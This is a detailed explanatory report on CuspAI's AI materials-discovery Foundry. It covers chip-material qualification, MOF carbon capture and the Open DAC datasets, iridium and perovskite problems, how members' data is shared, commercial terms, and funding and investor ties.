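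*Compatibility* means that the material must not damage anything else in the chip or the factory. Metal wiring goes on after the transistors, so later steps usually have to stay below about 400 °C. The manufacturer also has to be able to shape the material by etching or polishing it. Copper is hard to etch with gases because few of its compounds evaporate at ordinary process temperatures, so manufacturers fill trenches with it instead. They also keep equipment used for copper away from wafers with exposed transistors, because stray copper can ruin them. Factories have to check every new element for similar risks, and may have to set aside expensive machines for it.

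*Reliability tests* have to predict years of use from days or weeks of measurement. In a wire, the flow of electrons slowly pushes atoms along until a gap opens. Engineers speed this up by heating test wires and increasing the current. The effect of temperature alone follows

lifetime ∝ exp(*E*/*kT*),

where *E* is the energy barrier to the movement of atoms, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. Suppose a wire survives 100 hours at 300 °C. If *E* is 0.9 eV, this corresponds to about 140 years at 105 °C. If *E* is 0.6 eV, it corresponds to only six. Engineers know *E* for copper from decades of experience, but for a new metal they have to measure it at several temperatures and on many wires.

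*Qualification* is the customer's final decision to accept a material. The chipmaker runs the material through the full production process, checks how many chips work and repeats the tests on several batches. A factory that processes 100,000 wafers a month, each worth $15,000, would lose $15 million a month if a new material spoiled 1% of them. After approval, the chipmaker may have to repeat some tests even if it only changes supplier.

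### Which delays AI can shorten

AI design most directly shortens the search for a material, which is only one part of developing chips, as it was with Kemira's adsorbents. Applied Materials is trying to shorten the later stages as well at its EPIC centre, where chipmakers, suppliers and researchers work together on production-scale equipment. It wants to cut the time from early research to manufacturing by as much as half, according to TimesTech's *Applied Materials Partners with SCREEN Holdings for Advanced Wafer Cleaning at EPIC*. Three American universities, including Stanford, agreed to join in May 2026 (Applied Materials, 2026). The centre has equipment that most of the Foundry's laboratories lack, but neither Applied Materials nor CuspAI has said that Foundry projects can use it.

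AI can also speed up the tuning of a manufacturing process, for example by choosing which temperatures and gas flows to test next. Applied Materials is already working on this outside the Foundry, in a joint laboratory with the National University of Singapore, according to TechNode Global. CuspAI has described MIRA as planning how to synthesise a material, but has not described it as tuning a chip factory, so a rival's software or a member's own may do this better.

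Heating wires for weeks and running full production batches will be harder to speed up. A simulation can estimate *E* before anyone makes a wire, which helps rule out weak candidates, but a chipmaker will still want to see real wires survive testing. David Fairen-Jimenez, a molecular engineer at the University of Cambridge who doesn't work with CuspAI, told Bloomberg that machine learning has sped up materials development, but that designing a radically better material is still slow and expensive. He doesn't expect "some magic coming from machine learning alone". When CuspAI made several of its early carbon-capture designs, none beat the products already on the market, Edwards said.

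Better predictions could save more time than a faster search. If each attempt to bring a material into a production process took three years and half of the attempts failed, a company would need six years on average to get one success. If MIRA could rule out enough bad candidates to raise the success rate to 75%, the average would fall to four years. To do that, it would have to predict contamination, etching problems and early wire failures as well as the property the customer asked for. Chipmakers and their suppliers keep most records of such failures private, and the crystal-structure databases CuspAI has licensed don't contain them.

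## Materials for energy, transport and carbon capture

At the launch, CuspAI described only one Foundry project as under way, its partnership with A*STAR. The project's only applications are carbon capture, chips and electronics. Some members have named other fields that interest them. The other members' likely work can only be inferred from what they sell.

| Application | Members | Who announced it |
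|---|---|---|
| Carbon capture | A*STAR | CuspAI and A*STAR |
| "Sustainable energy applications" | Hyundai Motor Group | Hyundai, ten months before the launch |
| Using less iridium in hydrogen production | Johnson Matthey, Umicore | Nobody; implied by their business |
| Longer-lasting perovskite solar cells | Oxford PV, Caelux | Nobody; Oxford PV mentioned solar materials in general |
| Organic electronics | Universal Display Corporation | Universal Display, without naming a project |
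| Materials design for Korean manufacturers | LG CNS | LG CNS, a week after the launch |

### How a MOF takes carbon dioxide from air

In direct air capture, fans blow air through a material that traps carbon dioxide. In a metal-organic framework (MOF), the gas sticks to the walls of the pores, for example at metal atoms with a free bonding position or between flat carbon rings that face each other. When the pores are full, the operator closes the chamber and heats it or lowers the pressure. This releases the carbon dioxide for storage, and the MOF can be used again.

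Air contains about 420 parts per million of carbon dioxide, so a plant has to move at least 1.3 million cubic metres of air to collect a tonne. A MOF that binds the gas weakly will hold almost none at this concentration, but one that binds it too strongly is expensive to run because the operator has to put the binding energy back in to release the gas. A binding energy of 0.5 eV per molecule is about 300 kilowatt-hours per tonne. Many existing absorbents, such as liquid amines, bind more strongly and need more heat.

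Water vapour makes this much harder. At 25 °C and 50% relative humidity, air contains about 37 water molecules for every molecule of carbon dioxide, so about 15 tonnes of water pass through the plant with each tonne of carbon dioxide. Water molecules are small and have strongly charged ends, which attach easily to exposed metal atoms. They take up space in the pores, and driving them off requires extra energy. If a MOF held two water molecules for each carbon dioxide molecule, each bound by 0.5 eV, the energy needed for release would triple. Water also damages some frameworks over time, and drying the air first takes a lot of energy.

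A site that bound both gases equally strongly would therefore hold mostly water. To hold equal amounts, it would have to bind carbon dioxide more strongly by roughly

*kT* ln 37 ≈ 0.09 eV,

ignoring differences in how freely the two molecules can move. The best choice also depends on the climate. A MOF for humid air at sea level will have a different structure from one for dry mountain air, as Human Progress' *AI models are dreaming up the materials of the future* explains.

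### The Open DAC datasets

Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology led the first large attempt to calculate this competition with DFT. For *The Open DAC 2023 Dataset and Challenges for Sorbent Discovery*, Sriram, Choi and colleagues (2023) started mainly from MOFs that chemists had already made and recorded in the Cambridge Structural Database. They left out frameworks with pores narrower than 3.3 ångströms, about the width of a carbon dioxide molecule, and made copies with some organic linkers missing, because real MOFs have such defects. They then placed carbon dioxide, water or both at several positions in each framework and let the atoms move to a lower-energy arrangement. The calculations took more than 400 million core-hours, or about 45,000 years on a single processor core.

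The researchers looked for MOFs that bind carbon dioxide by more than 0.5 eV and more strongly than they bind water. Of 5,079 MOFs without added defects, 135 (2.7%) met both conditions. An earlier search that used traditional formulas for the forces had found none. But the second condition is lenient, because a MOF that binds carbon dioxide only 0.02 eV more strongly than water would meet it and still fill mostly with water.

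| | Open DAC 2023 | Open DAC 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| DFT calculations | Nearly 39 million | Nearly 60 million |
| MOFs | 8,412 | About 15,000 |
| Gases | Carbon dioxide, water | Carbon dioxide, water, nitrogen, oxygen |
| Additions to the experimental MOFs | Missing linkers | Missing linkers, amine groups, generated frameworks |
| Authors from CuspAI | None | 5 of 16 |

The second dataset also corrected a fault in the first. The strength of binding comes from a subtraction:

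*E*(binding) = *E*(MOF with gas) − *E*(empty MOF) − *E*(gas).

A negative result means the gas binds. In *An open dataset of gas adsorption in deformable metal-organic frameworks*, Sriram, Brabson and colleagues (2025) found that a gas molecule can push a framework into a new shape that has a lower energy even after the molecule has gone. The 2023 calculations had often used an empty MOF with too high an energy, which exaggerated the binding. Correcting this weakened the calculated binding by a median of more than 0.1 eV. For any one MOF, the correction shifts the binding energies of carbon dioxide and water by the same amount, so it doesn't change which binds more strongly. But some of the 135 promising MOFs would probably now miss the 0.5 eV threshold.

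The researchers also attached amines, nitrogen-containing groups that can react with carbon dioxide, to many of the frameworks. On average, the amines strengthened the binding of carbon dioxide and water about equally. The researchers cautioned that their method didn't always place carbon dioxide near an amine, so the result doesn't settle whether amines help in humid air.

### What CuspAI contributed

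Kahn (2025), in *AI for chemistry startup CuspAI raises $100 million*, wrote that CuspAI had helped create Open DAC and that the dataset contained more than 100 million data points. CuspAI contributed only to the 2025 dataset. CuspAI's five authors, including Max Welling, generated new MOFs and some crowded arrangements of gas molecules, and one of them, Pim de Haan, led a test of predicted gas uptake. Researchers at Meta, Georgia Tech and Oak Ridge conceived the study.

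The figure of 100 million is also too high for either dataset. The original abstract of Meta's *The Open DAC 2025 Dataset for Sorbent Discovery in Direct Air Capture* (2025) gave nearly 70 million calculations, which the current version lowers to nearly 60 million. Adding the 2023 total to the original figure would give more than 100 million but count many calculations twice, because the 2025 dataset builds on the 2023 one.

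The paper's description of CuspAI's in-house generator may be its most useful part for outsiders. The generator is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, rather than a diffusion model that builds crystals atom by atom. It generates a MOF as a sequence that lists the pattern of connections, the metal clusters and the organic linkers. A separate program then assembles these parts into a three-dimensional structure.

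The generator proposed 53,000 MOFs. CuspAI's researchers relaxed them, simulated them at room temperature and discarded any that exploded or collapsed. They also removed structures with overlapping atoms, unsuitable pores or more than 250 atoms in the unit cell. About 4,000, or 7.5%, were left, though some of the others were rejected only for their size. The researchers chose 460 of the remaining MOFs by repeatedly taking the one least like those already selected. These 460 make up about 3% of the frameworks in the dataset.

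The MOFs were selected for variety rather than for capturing carbon dioxide, so the exercise doesn't show whether CuspAI can design a good absorbent. MIRA may also use a different generator by now. The dataset gives CuspAI little advantage over its rivals because Meta lets anyone use it, even commercially, under the Creative Commons licence listed on FAIR Chem's *ODAC25*.

### Predicting uptake from dry and humid air

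De Haan's test measured how well different potentials predict a MOF's uptake at low pressure. The program inserts a gas molecule at many random positions in the pores and calculates its interaction energy *E* at each one. The uptake is proportional to the average of

exp(−*E*/*kT*),

so a few positions with strong binding count far more than many with weak binding.

For carbon dioxide, the medium version of Meta's UMA was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.0145 eV. At room temperature, an error of that size makes the predicted amount of gas too high or too low by a factor of 1.8, compared with 3.2 for a traditional formula. Repeated laboratory measurements of the same MOF differed by 0.016 eV on average, so experiments could hardly show a further improvement. For nitrogen, which was not in UMA's MOF training data, the traditional formula was more accurate than UMA.

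However, this test used dry gases in a few well-known, fairly rigid MOFs. In a separate test on 59 MOFs, the potentials trained on the new data struggled to identify frameworks that change shape when a molecule enters. Sriram and colleagues did not try to predict how much carbon dioxide a MOF would hold in humid air, because simulated water molecules form clusters and the calculation gets stuck. One of them, Medford, still called finding absorbents for humid air "a formidable challenge" in a July 2026 abstract, *Large Scale Datasets and Machine Learning for Direct Air Capture*.

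Some of CuspAI's own carbon-capture designs have reached laboratory tests, but Edwards has said the early ones did not beat existing products. The day after the launch, Axios (2026) reported that he saw turning virtual designs into physical products as the company's hardest challenge.

### Hyundai's work with CuspAI

Hyundai Motor Group took part in CuspAI's September 2025 funding round and said the two companies would work on "sustainable energy applications". Kahn suggested this could mean batteries or better hydrogen fuel cells, and later accounts sometimes present his suggestion as the plan.

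Hyundai's own announcement was broader. Hyundai Motor Group (2025) reported in November that it had signed an agreement in Cambridge to set up a framework for working with CuspAI "across multiple domains". It wants to use AI to make materials for future vehicles more efficient, durable and stable, but it named no material, budget or deadline. Framework agreements usually set general terms and leave individual projects for later.

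Hyundai and CuspAI had evidently begun some work together by July 2026. Heung-Soo Kim, who heads Hyundai's global strategy office, said on CuspAI's site that the group had been working closely with the company on "fundamental materials science challenges". His wording suggests that the research is at an early stage, and neither company has reported a candidate material or a test.

GMX's *Jeff Bezos and UK government invest in British startup CuspAI* also lists batteries among the Foundry's aims, and Sovereign AI includes them among the applications it hopes for, but neither names a project.

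### Iridium in hydrogen production

Hydrogen for fuel cells can come from an electrolyser, which uses electricity to split water. One leading type has a thin plastic membrane that lets only hydrogen ions through. On one side of the membrane, water gives up oxygen:

2H₂O → O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻.

The hydrogen ions make the surroundings strongly acidic, and the acid and high voltage together corrode most metals. Manufacturers depend on iridium oxide because it speeds up the reaction and survives these conditions.

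Iridium costs about $160 a gram, and electrolysers alone could need more than 75% of the annual supply unless they use less of it, a Rice University researcher told Hydrogen Central. If one gigawatt of electrolysers contains 400 kilograms of iridium and the world produces 7.5 tonnes a year, three quarters of that output would be enough for about 14 gigawatts of new electrolysers a year, and the iridium in each gigawatt would cost $64 million. With 80% less iridium per gigawatt, the same supply would be enough for 70 gigawatts.

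The Rice team made a catalyst that uses about that much less iridium by placing iridium atoms inside a crystal of ruthenium oxide instead of coating its surface. According to Rice University's *Engineers slash iridium use in electrolyzer catalyst by 80%*, the catalyst matched the activity of pure iridium catalysts and stayed stable at high current. But it replaces most of the iridium with ruthenium, which is also on CuspAI's list of metals to avoid.

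CuspAI has not said it is working on electrolysers. Press reports link its interest in iridium to chipmaking, though GMX also mentions "other high-tech applications".

MIRA could search for oxides that need neither metal and calculate whether they should be stable in acid. Their lifetime would be much harder to predict. If an electrolyser with one milligram of catalyst per square centimetre must run for 50,000 hours, losing 20 billionths of a gram an hour from each square centimetre would use up all the catalyst in that time. Such slow losses often start at surface defects, which a calculation on a perfect crystal leaves out.

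Johnson Matthey and Umicore would be natural partners for this work because both make catalysts and refine and recycle platinum-group metals, which include iridium. Topsoe has less need for an iridium substitute because its electrolysers use a hot ceramic instead of an acidic membrane. It could use AI to look for ceramics that last longer at high temperatures, or for better catalysts for making ammonia and fuels. CuspAI's launch announcement mentions a catalyst "with a defined reaction profile" as something a partner might request, but doesn't connect it with any of these companies.

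### Why perovskite solar cells wear out

Perovskites are crystals with the general formula ABX₃. In most perovskite solar cells, B is lead, X is iodine or bromine, and A is caesium or a small organic ion. Manufacturers can put a thin perovskite layer on top of silicon. The perovskite absorbs blue and green light and gets more energy from it than silicon would, while the silicon absorbs the red and infrared light that passes through.

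The crystal is unstable because its ions are loosely bound. Moisture can break it down, and heat can drive out some of the organic ions. In perovskites that contain both iodine and bromine, light can make the two separate into regions with different bandgaps, which lowers the voltage. Buyers expect a solar panel to last about 25 years. A panel that loses 1% of its output each year will still produce 78% of the original amount by then, while one that loses 3% a year will produce only 47%.

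Even without moisture or light, the ions have to fit together. Chemists estimate the fit from their radii *r*:

*t* = (*r*(A) + *r*(X)) / [√2 (*r*(B) + *r*(X))].

Perovskites usually form when *t* is between about 0.8 and 1. With lead and iodine, *t* is about 0.81 for caesium and about 0.99 for formamidinium, a common organic ion. Both compounds tend to change at room temperature into yellow crystals that make poor solar cells, because caesium is almost too small and formamidinium almost too large. Mixing 15% caesium with 85% formamidinium brings *t* to about 0.96 and makes the crystal more stable.

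The number of possible mixtures makes this a good problem for AI. With three kinds of A ion and two kinds of X ion, varied in steps of 5%, there are 4,851 compositions, not counting the choice of protective coating. A model can rank them by stability and bandgap, and robots can make the highest-ranked ones. But a full test still takes weeks or months of exposing finished cells to heat, light and moisture. A cell may also fail at the edge of the perovskite layer even when the crystal itself is sound.

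Oxford PV, which makes perovskite-on-silicon cells, told CuspAI that AI could greatly shorten the path from scientific insight to product, but did not mention stability or a particular project. Caelux, an American company, puts perovskite on glass that panel makers can place over ordinary silicon cells. It is probably interested in more durable crystals, but CuspAI has not described its role.

### Organic electronics

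Universal Display Corporation develops the compounds that emit light in OLED screens. Julie Brown, its chief technical officer, named no specific compound but said initiatives like the Foundry could uncover opportunities "across the broader field of organic electronics". She listed performance, efficiency and sustainability as the aims and said machine learning was already useful at every stage, from discovery to improving a manufacturing process.

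The company's business suggests two possible projects. One is to find an iridium-free compound that is as efficient as those containing iridium, which would remove a dependence on a scarce metal. Many of the company's compounds contain iridium because electricity puts about three quarters of the excited molecules into a state from which ordinary organic compounds barely emit light. A heavy atom such as iridium lets molecules in that state emit light too.

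The other would be a longer-lasting blue emitter. A blue photon carries about 2.7 eV, compared with 2.0 eV for a red one, so a blue-emitting molecule has to store more energy before emitting light. If one excited molecule transfers its energy to another, the second can have more than enough to break a chemical bond. As with chip precursors, the Cambridge Structural Database contains many similar molecules, but UMA can't predict how they absorb and emit light.

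### The remaining industrial members

LG CNS, the information-technology company of South Korea's LG group, has described its role in more detail than any other member in this section. The launch announcement gave only its name, but on 27 July 2026 the company said it would be CuspAI's delivery partner in Korea (Nam, 2026, *LG CNS joins global AI alliance for new materials discovery*). It will help manufacturers of chips, chemicals and energy products use CuspAI's platform without buying expensive research equipment or computing systems. LG CNS will prepare the manufacturers' data, interpret the validation results, and run and maintain the platform (Shin, 2026, *LG Corp. Joins Global AI New Materials Alliance as a Founding Member*).

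LG CNS says its customers will not need their own AI team. They may not need one to run the software, but LG CNS or CuspAI would still have to supply the experts that Welling says each new class of materials requires. LG CNS has not named a customer. The obvious first ones would be other LG companies, which make chemicals, batteries and displays.

Three other members made general statements. Mitsui Chemicals expects faster research and a higher success rate for new businesses. 3M wants to discover materials and move them to large-scale production faster, and SoftBank hopes for advances in energy, computing and the life sciences.

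Neither the launch announcement nor the statements on CuspAI's site describe a role for Henkel, Goodyear or Shimadzu. Shimadzu makes scientific instruments, so it could supply the Foundry's laboratories as well as use the platform. Henkel's adhesives and Goodyear's rubber would be a difficult test for MIRA because both consist largely of tangled polymer chains, which are rare in CuspAI's crystal-structure databases.

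## What members share, what stays private and who has invested

Henkel and Goodyear could fill that gap with their own records of polymers they have made and tested. But like most Foundry members, they compete partly on what they know about their materials. In its launch announcement, which North American Clean Energy reproduced, CuspAI promises to protect each partner's data in a private instance, a separate copy of the platform. It also promises that every validated result from a Foundry programme will add to CuspAI's own dataset, so that its "data advantage widens with each programme completed". It is hard to see how a result that never leaves one member's copy could improve the system for anyone else.

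### What a private instance can protect

CuspAI has not explained how private instances work. In the usual design for such software, the supplier trains a base model on its own data and gives each customer a copy. Each customer's requirements and measurements change only its own copy. Improvements to the base model reach every customer, but no customer's data or adjustments go back to the supplier. If CuspAI uses this design, MIRA could learn from each experiment, as the announcement describes, without any other member benefiting.

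Some information has to leave the private instance, because a laboratory can't make a candidate material without its structure and a recipe. If MIRA sends the job to imec or A*STAR, the staff there will see both, and they may be making samples for a rival in the same month. Welling says experts have to help set up each new class of material, so CuspAI's own scientists may also move between projects. Separate servers can't prevent leaks through either group, so contracts have to cover both risks.

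### Four ways to keep both promises

Suppose Tokyo Electron uses MIRA to find a precursor for a new film. The company tests 200 compounds, and 190 break down before they reach the bottom of a deep hole. CuspAI could let other members benefit from this work in several ways.

CuspAI could share only *model updates*. Tokyo Electron's copy of the model would learn from the 200 tests and send back changes to its numerical parameters, but not the tests. No source suggests that CuspAI does this.

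It could share only *laboratory results*. Tokyo Electron would keep its specifications and product plans secret but return the measurements. This best matches the wording of the launch announcement, which refers to results "returned through Foundry programmes". But a measurement is of little use for training without the structure of the material measured, and the structure is often what a company most wants to hide. CuspAI could more easily share results from its own projects or from work with public laboratories.

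Members could also share *by consent*. Tokyo Electron might release the 190 failures, or compounds it has already patented, and keep the rest private. TNW describes members as pooling their data. An undated profile by the trade fair Hannover Messe, from when CuspAI had about 20 employees and well before the Foundry, lists company data from collaborations among CuspAI's data sources. The profile shows that partners had given CuspAI data, but not that CuspAI used the data to train models for other customers. Nobody has described a procedure for giving consent.

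Finally, CuspAI could reuse only its methods. It would keep no record of Tokyo Electron's compounds, but it would add to MIRA a test for early breakdown that every later customer could run. This fits Welling's remark to Latent Space that some knowledge carries over between projects.

The clearest evidence on what stays private comes from LG CNS, CuspAI's delivery partner in Korea, which said that customers' data will sit on dedicated servers and will not be used to train AI models, as Nam reported. Taken literally, this rules out sharing model updates as well as results, because an update comes from training on the data, but it would still allow methods to be reused.

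But LG CNS was describing a service for Korean manufacturers, and founding members may have different terms. Shin, reporting the same news, also wrote that the Foundry aims to bring participating companies' experimental data into CuspAI's platform. The best-supported explanation is that members share methods, but that does not fit CuspAI's claim that every validated result adds to its dataset. CuspAI could be counting only results that members agree to release, or it may have overstated how much it will receive.

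CuspAI has a commercial reason to make both promises, because customers want their results kept private and investors want each project to make the company harder to catch. Welling told Latent Space that CuspAI's "moat", its protection against competitors, is the data it can obtain and the difficulty of building the platform. If customers keep all their results, each project improves only the platform.

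### Why rival toolmakers might hold back

Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron often sell competing machines to the same chipmakers. If Tokyo Electron ran 200 precursor tests at $5,000 each and 190 failed, it would have spent $1 million. A shared model trained on the results would steer Lam away from those 190 failures without Lam paying for the tests or seeing the measurements.

All three companies could still be better off sharing. Suppose each company's data are worth $2 million to each of the other two, and sharing them costs the owner $3 million in lost advantage. If all three share, each gains $4 million and loses $3 million, a net gain of $1 million. But a company that withholds its data while the other two share gains $4 million and loses nothing. Each company therefore has a reason to withhold its data, and if all three do, none of them gains anything.

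A contract could fix this by giving the improved model only to companies that contribute. A company that held back would then gain nothing, so contributing would be worthwhile as long as the other two also contributed. CuspAI has not announced such a rule.

If Lam asks for a metal that forms below 350 °C inside a trench 10 nanometres wide, a competitor could infer from the request alone what kind of machine Lam is planning. The three companies' statements on CuspAI's site don't mention sharing data. Applied Materials and Lam could use their process expertise entirely within a private instance.

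### How drug companies trained a model together

Ten drug companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer, Novartis and Germany's Merck, faced the same problem in MELLODDY, a European project that ran from 2019 to 2022 with a budget of about €18 million. Each had decades of molecule test results that it did not want the others to see. Nvidia was one of the technology partners, so at least one of the Foundry's core partners has experience with this kind of arrangement.

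The companies used *federated learning*, which trains one model on data that stay in different places. Each participant receives the same model, trains it briefly on its own data and returns only the changes to the parameters. A coordinator averages the changes and sends out the improved model for another round. In the simplest version, with *n* participants, each parameter *w* changes as follows:

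*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (*Δ*₁ + *Δ*₂ + … + *Δ*ₙ)/*n*,

where *Δ*₁ is the change from the first participant, and so on. If three companies' data would change a parameter by +0.10, +0.04 and −0.02, the shared model changes it by +0.04.

The coordinator doesn't have to see the individual changes. Each pair of companies can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts. The values that reach the coordinator look meaningless, but the random numbers cancel when the coordinator adds the values together.

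MELLODDY's companies also shared only part of the network. The shared layers turned a molecule's structure into a general description, and each company's private layers used that description to predict the results of its own tests. The companies therefore didn't have to tell each other what they were testing for. Someone with access to a trained model can still sometimes work out whether a particular molecule was in its training data, so the partners had the platform audited for privacy and security.

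The project covered more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules. The partners reported that the shared models were about 4% better than the companies' own at classifying molecules as active or inactive, and about 2% better at estimating how strong that activity was. They could also make confident predictions for a roughly 10% wider range of molecules. All ten companies improved their models for at least one type of prediction, but adding more data brought smaller and smaller gains.

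These gains are modest for such a large collection of data, but they don't directly predict what the Foundry's members would gain. The average MELLODDY company contributed about 260 million measurements, while a MOF laboratory might make only 1,000 samples in six months. When data are this scarce, another member's results could help much more. They might not help at all, though, if the two members make unrelated products, such as tyres and memory chips.

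MELLODDY's largest improvements were in predicting drug safety and how the body absorbs and removes a drug, which most drug companies test in similar ways. The Foundry's closest equivalents would be common tests, such as whether a MOF survives in water or at what temperature a precursor breaks down. CuspAI could sensibly start with these if it wanted to try federated learning.

### The missing commercial terms

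CuspAI has not published a membership agreement. The table shows what is known about four important terms.

| Term | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Some customers pay CuspAI for projects | Whether members pay to join, and what a project costs |
| Ownership of discoveries | LG CNS says its customers keep the rights to new materials | Whether founding members do too, and who owns rejected designs or inventions made with a laboratory |
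| Exclusivity by field | Nothing | Whether CuspAI can develop the same kind of material for two competitors |
| Leaving | Nothing | Whether CuspAI deletes a member's data, and whether the member keeps its trained copy of MIRA |

Welling described two kinds of deal to Latent Space. In one, CuspAI and a partner such as Kemira commit to working together long term. In the other, a customer pays for a single task, such as training a potential for a particular problem. By April 2026 CuspAI had won commercial contracts worth tens of millions of dollars, according to an anonymous source quoted in Sun's *Temasek-backed CuspAI set to boost value above US$1 bil*.

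Ownership is most complicated for designs that a customer doesn't choose. Kemira's project left thousands of designs off the shortlist. CuspAI could offer them to another water-treatment company if it owns them, but potentially useful ones may go unused if Kemira does.

Exclusivity matters because private instances may contain the same base model. If Applied Materials and Lam ask for nearly the same film, their separate copies of MIRA could propose some of the same compounds. Patents generally go to whoever files first, so the company that asked a month later could pay for a search and find that its competitor has already claimed the best compound.

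CuspAI may also compete with its members. Edwards told Kahn in 2025 that the company was designing materials to order for large partners and developing others for its own projects, though it had concentrated on the orders. Welling later said CuspAI was pursuing one especially ambitious material with a partner he didn't name. A member would want to know whether CuspAI can use lessons from the member's project to develop these materials.

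When a member leaves, CuspAI can easily delete the member's files, but removing their influence from a model already trained on them is much harder. The surest method is to train the model again without the data, which could be expensive. If the data affected only the member's private copy of the model, CuspAI could delete that copy or hand it over.

### CuspAI's funding

Kleiner Perkins and New Enterprise Associates (NEA), two American venture capital firms, led the $450 million Series B, which valued CuspAI at $2.6 billion. If that valuation includes the new money, the investors bought about 17% of the company.

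Jeff Bezos's family office, Bezos Expeditions, made a "significant" investment in the round, according to Tech.eu's *Jeff Bezos and Sovereign AI back CuspAI in $450M raise*. Sun noted that Bezos also backs a competitor, Project Prometheus, which had about $6 billion in funding by April 2026. That is roughly nine times CuspAI's total funding.

Britain's Sovereign AI and the Netherlands' Invest-NL, both state investors, joined the round as new backers. The amounts they invested are not public. Sovereign AI usually invests between £5 million and £10 million, according to Tech.eu, while TNW puts the lower limit at £1 million. Even £10 million would be about 3% of the round and 0.5% of the company, so the British fund's support is more useful to CuspAI as an endorsement than as money. Sovereign AI wants to help companies like CuspAI grow while staying in Britain. Invest-NL also has a national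 interest in the Foundry, because seven of the Foundry's 15 laboratories are Dutch.

| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Seed | $30 million | Not disclosed |
| September 2025 | Series A | $100 million | $520 million |
| By April 2026 | Extension of the Series A | Not disclosed | Close to $800 million |
| July 2026 | Series B | $450 million | $2.6 billion |
| | Sum of the disclosed amounts | $580 million | |

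CuspAI says it has raised over $650 million, at least $70 million more than this sum. Tech.eu puts the total at more than $670 million. The extension probably accounts for most of the difference. Sun reported that CuspAI raised more money after its Series A, but her anonymous sources didn't give the amount, and CuspAI declined to comment. If the extension raised $70 million at a valuation of $800 million, investors would have received about 9% of the company, which is plausible.

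The Series A may also have been slightly larger than the table shows. Quested (2025) gave it as "$100 million+" in *CuspAI confirms $100m+ raise from global heavyweights as Hyundai joins throng*. In the Latent Space interview, published in February 2026, Welling put the total at $130 million, which matches the seed round plus a Series A of exactly $100 million. Either the extension came later or he left it out. CuspAI has not published a breakdown.

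### Members who are also investors

Four of the 49 founding members have invested in CuspAI, directly or through their venture arms. Nvidia, Samsung and Hyundai took part in the Series A, and AMD joined in the Series B. Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises Kleiner Perkins and NEA on CuspAI’s US$450 Million Series B* (2026) doesn't list Nvidia, Samsung or Hyundai among the Series B investors. The law firm represented the two lead investors, so its list is probably reliable. The three companies may have put more money into the extension or been content with their existing stakes.

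Other members have ties to CuspAI through its advisers, a founder or a shared government owner.

| Member | Link to CuspAI | Public support for the Foundry |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Invested in 2025 | Promised computing |
| Hyundai Motor Group | Invested in 2025 | General endorsement |
| Samsung | Invested in 2025 | Name only |
| AMD | Invested in 2026; adviser Abhi Talwalkar is on its board | Name only |
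| Lam Research | Talwalkar is its chairman | General endorsement |
| Meta | Adviser Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist; Tech.eu also calls Meta a customer | Supplies UMA |
| University of Amsterdam | Welling is a professor there | Name only |
| University of Cambridge | Adviser Verity Harding directs a project there on AI and geopolitics | Offered robotic laboratories |
| A*STAR | Singapore's government owns both A*STAR and Temasek, which co-led the Series A | Offered its autonomous laboratory |

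Some of these links are weak. Harding's project has no obvious connection with Cambridge's robotic laboratories, and A*STAR and Temasek make their decisions separately. ASML, Martin van den Brink's former employer, isn't a founding member, though Sun calls it a CuspAI partner and Tech.eu calls it a customer.

Talwalkar's position is more sensitive because Lam competes with Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron, and an adviser could learn which materials CuspAI is developing for other toolmakers. Boards normally keep such a person out of the relevant discussions, and there is no evidence that Talwalkar has seen any member's data. But CuspAI has not said what rules apply to its advisers, and Lam's two rivals would have good reason to ask before sharing their plans.

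As investors, Nvidia and Hyundai gain if other people think well of CuspAI, so their praise is not independent evidence that MIRA works. The direct financial gain is small for companies of their size. A $10 million investment in the Series A would have been worth roughly $40 million after the Series B, allowing for the new shares CuspAI issued in between. Nvidia has a stronger reason to support the Foundry, since any success would increase demand for its chips. LG CNS has no known stake in CuspAI, but it also has a commercial interest because it will earn money from the company's platform in Korea.

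The investments are still some evidence in CuspAI's favour. Venture investors usually see confidential information about a company's technology and customers before they commit money, while most members that lent only their names probably saw none. But venture investors back many young companies and expect some to fail. Their investments show that they thought CuspAI might become much more valuable, which it can do by winning customers before any of its materials reaches a factory.

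Financial ties also can't explain most of the endorsements, because only two of the 22 member statements on CuspAI's site come from known investors, Nvidia and Hyundai.
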